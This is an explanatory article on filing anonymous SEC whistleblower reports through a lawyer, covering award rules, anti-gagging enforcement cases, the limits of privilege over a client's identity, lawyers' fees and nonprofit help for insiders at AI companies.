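# Anonymous whistleblowing to the SEC through a lawyer, and what it protects at AI companies

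## What the SEC program offers and what "anonymous" means in it

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces federal securities law, which governs how companies sell shares, bonds and other investments and what they tell investors. Its whistleblower program pays people for reporting violations and gives them some legal protection. A person can report without giving the SEC a name and still claim the reward if a lawyer files the report. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers used this route to challenge the company's nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a person to reveal specified information.

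The SEC's mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and help businesses raise capital, according to *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0* (2020), the agency's privacy assessment of its tip database. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists the kinds of conduct its staff want to hear about, including misleading statements about a company, insider trading, fraudulent share offerings and bribes to foreign officials. Staff cannot act on wrongdoing outside securities law, though they sometimes refer it to another agency. This restriction matters at AI companies because a concern about dangerous technology is not by itself a concern about investors.

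### The bargain

Congress created the program in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 21F, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, provides for payments to whistleblowers, bans retaliation (dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to a worker because of a report), and requires the SEC to protect whistleblowers' identities. The SEC's detailed rules took effect in August 2011.

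To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must be a person, or several people acting together, but need not work for the company. They must come forward voluntarily, which roughly means before the SEC or another authority asks them about the subject. Their information must be original, meaning that it comes from their own knowledge or analysis, the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else, and it isn't taken entirely from a court hearing, a government report or the news. It must also lead to a successful SEC action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, which include penalties, interest and disgorgement (the surrender of ill-gotten gains). Smaller actions that arise from the same facts count together toward the $1 million.

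If all this holds, the SEC must pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, which can be less than the amount a court orders. If a court orders a company to pay $20 million, and the company pays $5 million and goes bankrupt, the award is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. If several whistleblowers qualify, they divide that sum. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who had saved investigators a great deal of time and won an award, but received no payment because the agency had not yet collected anything.

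In that fiscal year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips. A case can take years to produce an award, so the two figures describe different groups. Even so, most people who send a tip are unlikely to receive an award.

### Anonymous and confidential filings

In a confidential filing, the SEC knows who the whistleblower is and has a legal duty to limit who else finds out. A whistleblower who files anonymously does so through a lawyer, who gives the SEC their own name and contact details but withholds the whistleblower's name.

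Confidentiality therefore depends on SEC staff keeping the whistleblower's name secret, and on the exceptions Congress made to their duty to do so. The SEC may have to reveal a whistleblower's identity to a defendant in a public proceeding, and it can share identifying information with other authorities. Anonymity requires less trust, at least at first, because staff cannot leak a name they have never had. In 2020 the SEC reported that people in most of its offices and divisions could search and view tips, although it could restrict sensitive notes and documents to certain users.

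The SEC's duty of confidentiality also applies to anonymous filers. It covers any information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity" of a whistleblower, which might include a memo that only four people received, even if it doesn't name the whistleblower.

Whistleblowers who want an award must also eventually give up their anonymity toward the SEC. Congress required them to disclose their identity before the SEC pays them, and the SEC's rules require their name on the award application, Form WB-APP. They apply only after the agency has won its case and published a notice. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* allows for gaps of more than three years between the first report and this point. A successful claimant is therefore anonymous to the SEC during the case and has only confidentiality afterward.

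### Anonymous to whom

A whistleblower might want to keep their name from the SEC, from their employer and colleagues, or from the public. The rule on lawyers deals directly only with the SEC, by allowing the whistleblower's name to be left off the report the agency receives.

Two other protections limit what the public can learn, whether or not the whistleblower gave the SEC a name. Congress exempted whistleblowers' identifying information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and the SEC generally refuses to comment on whether an investigation exists.

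Anonymity is hardest to keep from the employer, who may be able to identify a whistleblower even if the SEC doesn't have the person's name. The SEC's duty of secrecy limits what the employer can learn from the agency, but the employer has plenty of other evidence. Managers know who attended the meeting, who had access to the document and who complained about it last spring. If investigators then ask the company for one particular memo, the request is another clue.

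The SEC knew when it wrote its rules that a whistleblower's documents could reveal who they are. It therefore added an optional question to Form TCR ("Tip, Complaint or Referral"), which whistleblowers use to make their reports, asking which of the enclosed documents could identify them if a third party saw them. The answer should help investigators decide which documents to show and to whom. But this safeguard doesn't depend on having a lawyer, and whistleblowers who file under their own names can use it too.

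### Why an anonymous claim needs a lawyer

Congress required anyone who submits information anonymously, and claims an award for it anonymously, to have their own lawyer, but gave no reason in the statute. When the SEC (2010) proposed its rules, it listed this requirement among several measures to deter false reports. In the release adopting the final rules the following May, the SEC (2011) said the requirement was meant to prevent fraudulent submissions and to make it easier for the whistleblower and the staff to communicate.

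The SEC allowed anonymous reports because it expected many whistleblowers to want them. It required those whistleblowers to use a lawyer largely for its own benefit, not to hide their identity from their employers.

To be eligible for an award, a whistleblower must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. A perjury penalty has little force against someone who can't be identified, so an anonymous whistleblower's lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps the signed form, and certifies that the information is true and complete as far as the lawyer knows. If the SEC suspects deliberate lies, it can demand the signed form, and the lawyer must produce it within seven days. Representing a whistleblower counts as practice before the SEC, so the agency can also bar lawyers from that practice for misconduct.

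The SEC has many tips to sort through. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and the same two had submitted over 14,000 the year before. The SEC did not report whether either of them filed anonymously, so these numbers are evidence that bad tips burden the agency, but not that anonymous tips are worse than others.

Before the rules became final, the SEC received more than 240 public comment letters, plus some 1,300 form letters, but few of them concerned confidentiality. Bruce McPheeters, one of the commenters the SEC (2011) named in its footnotes, warned that anonymity could encourage false or overstated claims. Two commenters wanted a stricter rule requiring the lawyer to certify that the client could point to specific facts making a violation reasonably probable. Another objected that the certification would make lawyers responsible for a client's fraud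 even if they knew nothing about it.

The SEC rejected the probability test, reasoning that lawyers already have ethical obligations in their dealings with the agency. It also softened the certification by adding "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief", so that a lawyer who believes the client in good faith is safe. The resulting certification is a fairly modest filter that probably does more to stop people who invent things than people who are sincerely mistaken.

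The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, argued that the SEC has no authority to compel a lawyer to name an anonymous client. Under the final rules, the SEC doesn't need that authority in the case it cares about most, when it suspects deliberate falsehood, because the client must consent in advance to the lawyer handing over the signed form. Anonymity toward the SEC is therefore conditional from the start, though an honest whistleblower has little reason to fear the condition.

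The SEC's other stated purpose is communication, which also helps the whistleblower. Investigators usually need more than a first report. They may want someone to explain a complicated transaction or suggest which witnesses to call and which documents to request. In one case from fiscal year 2025, a group of whistleblowers met enforcement staff many times and shared an award of about $12 million. When the SEC sets the award percentage, it must consider the help it received from both the whistleblower and the lawyer. Through the lawyer, staff can question a whistleblower whose identity they don't know, and the answers can still count toward that percentage.

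The SEC also has to make sure it pays the right person. Congress barred awards to several groups, including employees of the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies, people convicted of a crime related to the case, and some auditors. The SEC cannot apply these exclusions to someone it cannot identify, and in 2011 it acknowledged that it was "more constrained" in checking the eligibility of anonymous whistleblowers. The signed form in the lawyer's file also helps here, because it connects the person who claims the award with the person who made the report, perhaps years earlier. Without some such record, anyone could claim an anonymous tip as their own after a large settlement.

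### Sending a nameless tip without a lawyer

Anyone can use the SEC's online form to report something without a lawyer. The SEC says in its *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) that members of the public can leave out their names. This is quick and free for someone who only wants the agency to know.

Someone who submits a tip outside the whistleblower program gives up eligibility for an award and the stronger form of confidentiality. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) instructs people who want this extra protection to file under the program, even if they have no interest in money. But according to the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024), a lawyer must complete the form for anyone who wants to file anonymously as a whistleblower. So an anonymous tipster without a lawyer seems to be left outside the program.

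Outside the program, the SEC still treats tips as nonpublic and does not ordinarily disclose who sent them. But it warns that "no guarantees of confidentiality are possible" for these tipsters, since a court might order disclosure, for example. Disclosure could hurt even someone who never gave a name if the tip contains that memo with four recipients, because the memo could help identify the sender.

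Investigators also can't talk with a tipster who gives no name, unless the tipster leaves a safe way to be reached. A person who sends the tip first and hires a lawyer months later risks losing the award, because the SEC's staff advise that an anonymous whistleblower must give the lawyer a signed Form TCR at the time of the submission.

For an engineer on a team of six, the SEC may well be the least worrying party that could learn their name. The manager who circulated the memo is much more worrying, because they can count its recipients. How much does a lawyer help keep the name from each of them?

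## Deciding whether the SEC can act on the concern

Before hiring a lawyer, the engineer has to work out whether the SEC can act on what they know. Most AI concerns that the agency can act on will involve a company deceiving the people who buy its shares, or anyone obstructing a report to the SEC, both of which securities law forbids. The law doesn't forbid a company to build a system that could help someone make a weapon, or to release it too early.

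### Deceiving investors

The main rule against deception is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act. It covers false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To win under this rule, the SEC must also show that whoever made the statement knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers some misstatements that are merely careless, if they are made by people selling securities.

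A whistleblower doesn't have to prove all this to make a report. In its 2011 release, the SEC asked only for a "possible violation", which may have already happened or be about to happen, and for information with a "facially plausible relationship" to it. Some commenters wanted to limit the program to material violations. The SEC refused because it preferred to receive the information and judge its importance itself. But the violation must be of federal securities law, so a developer could break a state AI statute without giving the SEC anything to investigate.

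The engineer needs to find out what the company told investors about safety, and whether it was true. This can be hard because someone who knows why the team cancelled a test may never have seen the slides shown to investors.

### Private companies and listed ones

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, because shares are securities whether or not they trade on a stock market. Private AI developers sell shares when they raise money from investors, and their staff sometimes sell shares to outsiders in company-organized sales called tender offers.

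The SEC has investigated one private developer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI the next month and sought internal records from current and former officials and directors. It wanted to know whether the company had misled its investors, according to ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. One person familiar with the inquiry said the SEC had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading. The episode is good evidence that the SEC can demand records from a private AI company, but it is not good evidence that OpenAI deceived anyone.

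A private company can largely choose what it tells investors, as long as it doesn't mislead them. A company that lists its shares must publish a prospectus before selling them to the public, then annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notices of certain events. SEC rules also require it to describe the material risks to its business. An engineer at a listed company can therefore read much of what investors were told and compare it with what happened.

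Listing also makes silence riskier for the company, because most of the SEC's disclosure rules apply only to companies that have to file public reports. The SEC can still enforce those rules directly after *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that saying nothing does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak.

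Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 19, 2026. OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork for a listing by July, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, are also public. Materiality may be harder to show at these larger companies than at Anthropic, whose business is its models, because one skipped test might matter little to a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software.

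A stock listing also protects staff under another law against retaliation, but it does not make the SEC a safety regulator. A listed developer that accurately describes a reckless plan to investors has not misled them about it.

### Contracts that silence staff

The SEC can also act on the contracts that companies ask people to sign. Under Rule 21F-17(a), no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible violation, including "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule exempts agreements covering certain information from a lawyer's representation of a client.

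The SEC reasoned in 2011 that an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement could deter someone from reporting even if no court would uphold the agreement. This seems right, because an employee with a mortgage is unlikely to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a clause is valid.

Rule 21F-17(b) lets SEC lawyers speak directly to an employee who approached the agency first, without asking the company's lawyer. Legal ethics rules often stop a lawyer from talking to someone on the other side without permission from that side's lawyer, but asking for permission here would reveal who had come forward.

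The rule's wording doesn't limit it to employers or listed companies. The lawyer Bishop observed in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it could seemingly apply to anyone, and the SEC's cases support this reading.

The first case, in April 2015, was against KBR, a technology and engineering firm in Houston. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement under which they could be disciplined, or even fired, for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) found no apparent instance of KBR preventing anyone from reporting a specific violation. KBR nevertheless paid $130,000 and added language telling employees that they could report to the SEC and other federal agencies without the company's approval.

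Guggenheim Securities, a financial firm, imposed a similar restriction on its whole staff. Its compliance manual "strictly prohibited" employees from initiating contact with a regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department, and threatened discipline for anyone who did, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). The firm repeated the policy in its annual training in 2018 and 2019. It changed the manual after SEC staff contacted the firm, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $208,912, according to the SEC.

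Other companies let people report but removed the financial incentive to do so. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, used exit agreements that allowed staff to file claims with government agencies but made some of them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 settlement on September 8, 2023, and warned private companies that the rule applied to them too. Monolith had 236 employees, according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem Think Again*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Being small or private therefore does not exempt an AI startup from the rule.

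Three weeks later the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million. From at least 2011 to 2019 it had made new employees promise not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. It also required about 400 departing employees to declare that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. Those who refused risked losing deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. In 2017 the firm told staff by email that they were free to talk to regulators, but the SEC (2023) faulted it for leaving the contracts unchanged for years afterward. Mondaq's *SEC Takes On Nondisclosure Agreements To Protect Whistleblower Program* reports that the SEC knew of at least one former employee who was initially discouraged from reporting by the firm's terms.

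The largest of these penalties involved clients rather than employees. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked hundreds of retail clients to sign confidential agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Broke Whistleblower Protection Rule, SEC Alleges* (2024) explained that these agreements barred clients from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. The firm agreed to pay $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

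All of these companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge had to decide whether an unenforced clause is enough to break the rule. In one contested case that did reach a ruling, a company called Collector's Coffee had made investors promise not to prompt investigations by government agencies. It sued an investor who had spoken to the SEC, and the company then told other investors about the lawsuit. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, Marrero (2021), a federal trial judge in New York, found that this clearly violated the rule. He also rejected arguments that the SEC had exceeded its authority, that the rule violated free speech, and that it couldn't protect people who had never worked for the company.

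This decision is good support for the rule itself, but somewhat weaker support for the SEC's practice of penalizing companies for clauses they never enforced. Collector's Coffee had gone to court to enforce its clause, and the judge gave that fact particular weight. A trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and KBR, Guggenheim and Monolith paid much less than that. Someone who reports only a bad contract at an AI company may get the contract changed but receive no award, unless the SEC brings other cases based on the same facts that bring total sanctions above $1 million.

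### Whether the SEC still brings these cases

SEC enforcement has fallen sharply since Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025. The agency filed 583 actions in fiscal year 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that actions against public companies fell by 71 percent in fiscal year 2026. The SEC also has fewer people to bring cases. For fiscal year 2026 it asked Congress to fund 1,178 enforcement positions, almost 17 percent fewer than it had filled two years earlier.

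The SEC still enforces Rule 21F-17. On May 22, 2026, it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose exit agreements closely resembled Monolith's. In return for severance pay, about 148 departing employees had waived any whistleblower award, though they kept the right to talk to the SEC. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) states that the SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had declined to report because of it. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before SEC staff contacted it, but some templates kept it until June 2024. The company paid $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement.

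Lawyers disagree about how much the Foot Locker order shows about the SEC's priorities. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) described the case as the first of its kind under Atkins and as a sign that whistleblower protection remains a priority. (It also said that every such case had settled, which overlooks Collector's Coffee.) The law firm Pillsbury thought it notable that the SEC had acted without any apparent fraud or harm to investors. Debevoise, however, expected the SEC to be "less active" under the rule but to keep pursuing clear violations, according to Ervine's *SEC Enforcement* (2026).

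Debevoise's reading fits the evidence best. The first case came 13 months after Atkins took office and ended in a small penalty. In its annual results, published in November, the SEC (2026) emphasized fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and false financial reporting. Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, criticized this emphasis in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* as a departure from decades of enforcing preventive rules. Rule 21F-17 is preventive because it applies before anyone has proved a fraud. But WilmerHale found that the agency still brings some non-fraud cases, and that whistleblower awards rose from $60 million to more than $158 million in fiscal year 2026.

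For false claims about safety, the closest guide may be the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company it sued after the SUNBURST cyberattack. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed one for fraud, based on a security statement on the company's website. The SEC abandoned the rest of the case in November 2025, citing its discretion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). An AI developer's published safety policy is similar to that security statement. A court might well hear a fraud claim based on one, but the present SEC may not want to bring it.

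### Three invented cases

Suppose a private developer is raising money and tells investors in a presentation that outside experts tested its new model's ability to help make biological weapons. An engineer knows that the company cancelled the test to meet a launch date. This concern fits the SEC route well because the claim is about a past event, so it is either true or false, and the company made it to people deciding whether to buy shares.

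The SEC would still have to show that the test mattered to investors, which would be easier if a large customer had insisted on it. It would also need evidence about what the people responsible for the presentation knew, because a fraud case would be difficult if they believed the test had happened. The case also depends on the company's wording. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove, and "we plan to test the model" may have been true when the company wrote it.

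Suppose the company starts a training run that its own safety staff consider reckless, and doesn't tell investors. The engineer may find this far more alarming than the cancelled test, but it is a poor basis for an SEC report because a private company generally has no duty to volunteer such information. The report would be stronger if the company had told investors that a safety committee approves every large run, but had started this one without that approval. Its silence would then leave investors with a false impression.

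If the developer is publicly traded, the engineer should also look at the risks described in its public reports. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, which had reported no material changes to its risks after Google discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. The court reasoned that describing a risk as only possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. So the SEC could do more with a tip that a training run had already caused a serious security breach than with a tip that staff feared it might.

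The decision is simpler if the concern is an exit agreement, such as one that offers severance pay to departing staff who promise to get the developer's consent before contacting any regulator. This concern fits the SEC route best, whether or not the company is listed, because the agreement closely resembles what KBR and Guggenheim did. The main evidence is the contract, so the engineer needs no evidence about the model or the investors. OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on restrictive contract terms in their 2024 complaint. However, the penalty may be too small for an award, and the SEC's action would not directly address the model.

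### Using investor law for AI safety

Someone who wants AI companies to answer for their safety claims could reasonably see securities law as a substitute for the AI reporting law that Congress has not passed. The SEC already has subpoena power, a confidential channel for reports, money to pay whistleblowers, and authority over private companies. A new AI agency would have to build all of this. Under securities law, a developer that boasts to investors about a safety test also takes a legal risk if it skips the test.

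Contract cases can help people whose concerns have nothing to do with investors. KBR's new wording covered other federal agencies as well as the SEC. If an AI company made a similar change, an engineer concerned about weapons or cyberattacks could more easily go to an agency that handles them.

The objection to relying on securities law is that it protects investors, whose interests can differ from everyone else's. A company can comply by promising less. If it stops telling investors that it runs safety tests, it can't mislead them by skipping the tests. If it warns them that its models could cause a catastrophe, the warning protects it from a claim that it hid the danger but doesn't reduce the danger.

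Aguilar and Bracy show how a public concern changes when someone restates it for the SEC. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that wants the agency to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's listing until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation almost completely controls who sits on the company's board and has sole authority over safety and security decisions. For someone worried about dangerous AI, that power could be a valuable safeguard. But when addressing investors, Aguilar and Bracy describe the foundation's control and its duty to the public as a "structural liability" because they might conflict with shareholders' returns.

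This objection is persuasive when the concern is the danger itself. It is much weaker when the report is about a plain lie or a gag clause, because the SEC can handle those without treating safety as a cost to shareholders. But the report that suits the SEC may not address what worries the engineer most. For example, the engineer could report the exit agreement and get it changed, and the training run could still go ahead.

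## Engaging a lawyer and knowing what the lawyer can keep secret

To keep their name from the SEC, the engineer must give it to a lawyer, along with proof of identity. The National Law Review explains that the lawyer must view a valid, unexpired government document. *How to File Claims Anonymously As An SEC Whistleblower*, a guide from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says that a copy of a passport or driver's license is usually enough.

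An engineer can use a nickname and a new email address to start talking to a lawyer, but not to file a report with the SEC. By the time the SEC receives the report, the lawyer's office has a signed Form TCR bearing the engineer's name, and probably a copy of their passport.

### Privilege and confidentiality

Attorney-client privilege prevents courts and agencies from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they told each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. The professional duty of confidentiality forbids lawyers to volunteer information about their clients, and it covers much more than privilege. In Washington, D.C., for example, the bar treats even the fact that someone has a lawyer as a secret. But the duty doesn't apply when the law or a court order requires disclosure.

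US courts generally hold that attorney-client privilege doesn't cover a client's identity, so usually only the lawyer's duty of confidentiality, which is weaker, protects the client's name. That duty forbids the lawyer from naming the client to an employer who asks, but it usually doesn't let the lawyer refuse a court order to do so. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's guide mentions the lawyer's ethical obligation to keep the name secret but not this limit on it.

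The SEC has gone to court to get clients' names from a law firm. Hackers had broken into the systems of Covington & Burling, a large firm in Washington, and the SEC wanted to know whether anyone had traded on stolen information or whether any clients had misled investors about the attack. Covington withheld the names of 298 affected clients. In *SEC v. Covington & Burling, LLP* (2023), a federal trial judge rejected the firm's claim of privilege, reasoning that a name would not reveal what advice the client had sought or received. The judge ordered Covington to name only the seven clients whose sensitive information the hackers might have reached, because the SEC had asked for more than it needed, not because privilege protected the other 291 names.

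The judge acknowledged an exception for cases where naming the client would in essence reveal a confidential communication. An anonymous whistleblower would need this exception if someone tried to force the lawyer to name them.

### Baird v. Koerner

The best-known case for the exception is the Ninth Circuit's *Baird v. Koerner* (1960). The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and from several other western states.

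In August 1956, some accountants and another lawyer consulted Alva Baird, a tax lawyer in Los Angeles, about clients who had underpaid their taxes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was not investigating the clients, but they wanted to be in the best position if it ever did. Baird mailed the IRS a cashier's check for $12,706.85, with a letter explaining that the money was extra tax owed by "one or more taxpayers" whose names he didn't know. The IRS summoned him and demanded the names of the taxpayers, the accountants and the other lawyer. Baird refused to identify the people who had consulted him. A trial judge found him in contempt and ordered him into custody until he answered, but suspended the order while he appealed.

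The Ninth Circuit sided with Baird. It accepted that privilege doesn't normally cover a client's name, but the IRS already knew that someone had admitted owing tax and could use the names only to find out who. Naming the clients would therefore have revealed what they had confided to a lawyer. The court added that the result could differ if the client had started a lawsuit, if someone else had hired the lawyer, if the client wanted help with a future crime or fraud, or if the lawyer was a defendant in a criminal case.

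Later decisions narrowed the exception or questioned its basis. Baird's case rested on California's law of privilege, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in *Colton v. United States* that federal law governs privilege in federal tax investigations. In *Dole v. Milonas* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, which had decided Baird's case, explained that it had protected the names because revealing them would in substance have revealed a confidential communication, not because they were incriminating.

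In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not let the Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm withhold clients' names from the IRS. An IRS audit had found that one of the firm's clients moved millions of dollars of unreported income through foreign accounts, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Fifth Circuit Rules that Law Firm Clients’ Identities Are Not Privileged* (2020). The IRS then asked for the names of other clients who might have done the same. ABA Journal's *Privilege doesn't protect law firm's client information from IRS summons* reports that the court refused to apply the exception that can make a client's identity privileged, calling it a "limited and rarely available sanctuary".

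None of these clients was a whistleblower, so the engineer would have to argue by analogy. An anonymous report is quite similar to Baird's check. The SEC already has the allegation that the company cancelled a safety test, and the engineer's name would reveal only who made the allegation. This makes the Covington decision less of a threat to the engineer, because in that case the SEC didn't know what the clients had told their lawyers.

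An employer could argue that the engineer told the lawyer about the test so that the lawyer would tell the SEC, and that information meant to be passed on was never confidential. Baird's check was also meant to be passed on, but a court could still accept the argument, especially outside the Ninth Circuit. The engineer has a reasonable claim to the exception, but it is too uncertain to risk a career on.

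Baird also never learned the taxpayers' names, so he couldn't have revealed them even in jail. The SEC's rules take away this protection because the lawyer has to check the engineer's identification, such as a passport, and so could reveal the name.

### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege also doesn't apply when a client uses a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer suspects nothing. It still covers conversations about past wrongdoing, such as the engineer's admission to having helped write a misleading presentation for investors. But if the engineer gives the lawyer a forged memo to send to the SEC, their conversations about the memo aren't privileged.

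Evidence gathering can be less clear. An employer might accuse the engineer of consulting the lawyer about how to steal company files. *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that some former SEC officials who now represent whistleblowers say they habitually direct clients to gather evidence in ways that would be illegal for the SEC itself. Those methods can still be lawful for an employee, who may already have permission to open the file. But the engineer should ask the lawyer before copying anything, because the lawyer can't make an illegal copy legal afterward.

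### Fees and the choice of cases

Most whistleblowers' lawyers work for a contingency fee, which means they take a share of any award and get nothing if there is none. The fee is typically 30 to 40 percent plus costs, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from AIWI, an organization that helps AI insiders find support, gives a range of 15 to 30 percent.

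If the SEC collected $1.5 million from an AI company, the whistleblower's award would be between $150,000 and $450,000. A lawyer charging 30 to 40 percent of it would earn between $45,000 and $180,000, perhaps after several years of work. A lawyer who could take a $50 million accounting fraud case instead would have an obvious financial reason to do so.

The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers’ Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024) points out that lawyers also don't have to explain why they turn someone away, whereas the SEC must give reasons when it grants or denies an award. An engineer rejected by three firms may not know whether the evidence was weak or the likely award too small. Asking the firms for their reasons can help, because a nonprofit might take a strong case even with no prospect of an award.

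### Platt's study of the lawyers

The most detailed evidence on this market comes from *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas who also wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. Platt used public records requests to find out which award winners had lawyers and who the lawyers were. He covered the SEC's program and a similar one at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. His data run from the start of the programs through 2020.

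Of the SEC's 130 awards, 87 had gone to people with lawyers, Platt said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. In total, they received about five times as much money as people without lawyers. Clients of a single firm received a fifth of all the money, and lawyers who had won an award before tended to win much larger ones than first-timers. Very small firms did well, but the large firms that usually defend companies were almost absent.

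Former SEC staff represented the winners of 30 awards. Platt calculated that about a quarter of the SEC's award money had gone to their clients, and that the lawyers' share might have been as much as $70 million. He argued that the agencies had in effect handed the job of sifting tips to a small, well-connected group of private lawyers with almost no public oversight.

These figures don't show how much a lawyer improves someone's chances. Platt asked the SEC how many tips came from people with lawyers, but it declined to say. He suspects the vast majority come from people without lawyers. If so, tips filed by lawyers succeed far more often, but this could be because lawyers pick the strongest cases.

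The evidence that former SEC staff get special treatment is also mixed. Their clients received 30 awards, 23 percent of the total, and about a quarter of the money, so these awards were about the same size on average as others. But from January 2021 to June 2022, their clients received at least 42 percent of the money, though Platt's data for this period were incomplete.

Schweller and Schepis (2022), in *WNN Exclusive*, reviewed the same records for Whistleblower Network News and rejected Platt's conclusions. They counted 64 successful law firms, of which only 12 had former SEC employees. They also counted 54 winners without lawyers, but don't explain why Platt counted only 43. They found no document showing favoritism and suggested that lawyers who boast of their access are trying to attract clients. The publication isn't neutral, since Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who obtained the records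 for it, represents whistleblowers. The SEC also denied favoring its former staff, according to *SEC whistleblower awards program may have revolving-door problem, study says*.

Schweller and Schepis are right that the program is open to outsiders. But a program can pay clients of 64 firms and still pay most of its money to clients of a few, so this doesn't refute Platt's finding that the money is concentrated.

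Platt also worries that high fees deter good whistleblowers from coming forward. A reader of his blog post objected that most whistleblowers care more about doing the right thing and whether the regulator will act than about fees. An engineer who wants to file anonymously can't avoid the fee by filing alone, and so has more reason than other whistleblowers to compare lawyers' terms.

Some former officials boast that they call friends at the SEC before filing to ask whether a client's information would interest them. This could save the engineer from a pointless filing. But the SEC's stronger duty of confidentiality covers only reports filed under the program, so it may not protect details that a lawyer mentions in an earlier call. The engineer should decide whether the lawyer makes such a call and what the lawyer may reveal.

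### Free and nonprofit help

A false statement to investors about a safety test could lead to a large award if investors had put billions of dollars into the company. A complaint about an exit agreement probably wouldn't lead to any award, because penalties like Foot Locker's are too small to qualify, and without an award a lawyer on a contingency fee would earn nothing.

Several nonprofits take these cases. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists organizations that help AI insiders, with their fees and where they operate. Whistleblower Aid, which represented Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko of Twitter, charges nothing except a small share of any SEC award. About half its cases involve technology, and it lets people make first contact anonymously. But AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* notes that the organization doesn't take cases without suspected law-breaking, so it might take a case about the exit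 agreement but not one about the reckless training run.

Psst.org and The Signals Network offer free legal help and can also pay for things such as therapy and living expenses during a case. Psst.org has a lawyer licensed in California and runs an encrypted system called the Safe, where people can leave a concern and wait to see whether someone else has reported something similar. The Government Accountability Project, which has defended whistleblowers for more than 40 years, charges greatly reduced rates and takes some cases for free.

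LASST runs a legal defense fund for AI safety whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund's own lawyers give free, privileged advice, the fund gives grants to pay other lawyers, and whistleblowers don't have to prove financial hardship. The grants can cover responding to a subpoena. This could be valuable because a lawyer who expects no award may be reluctant to spend months in court trying to keep a client's name secret. However, Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed the fund as inactive in April 2026, so the engineer should check whether it still accepts applications.

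AIWI recommends approaching one organization at a time, so fewer people know about the case. It also warns that conversations with AIWI itself are not privileged. The engineer can ask it which organization to call, but shouldn't tell it what happened at work.

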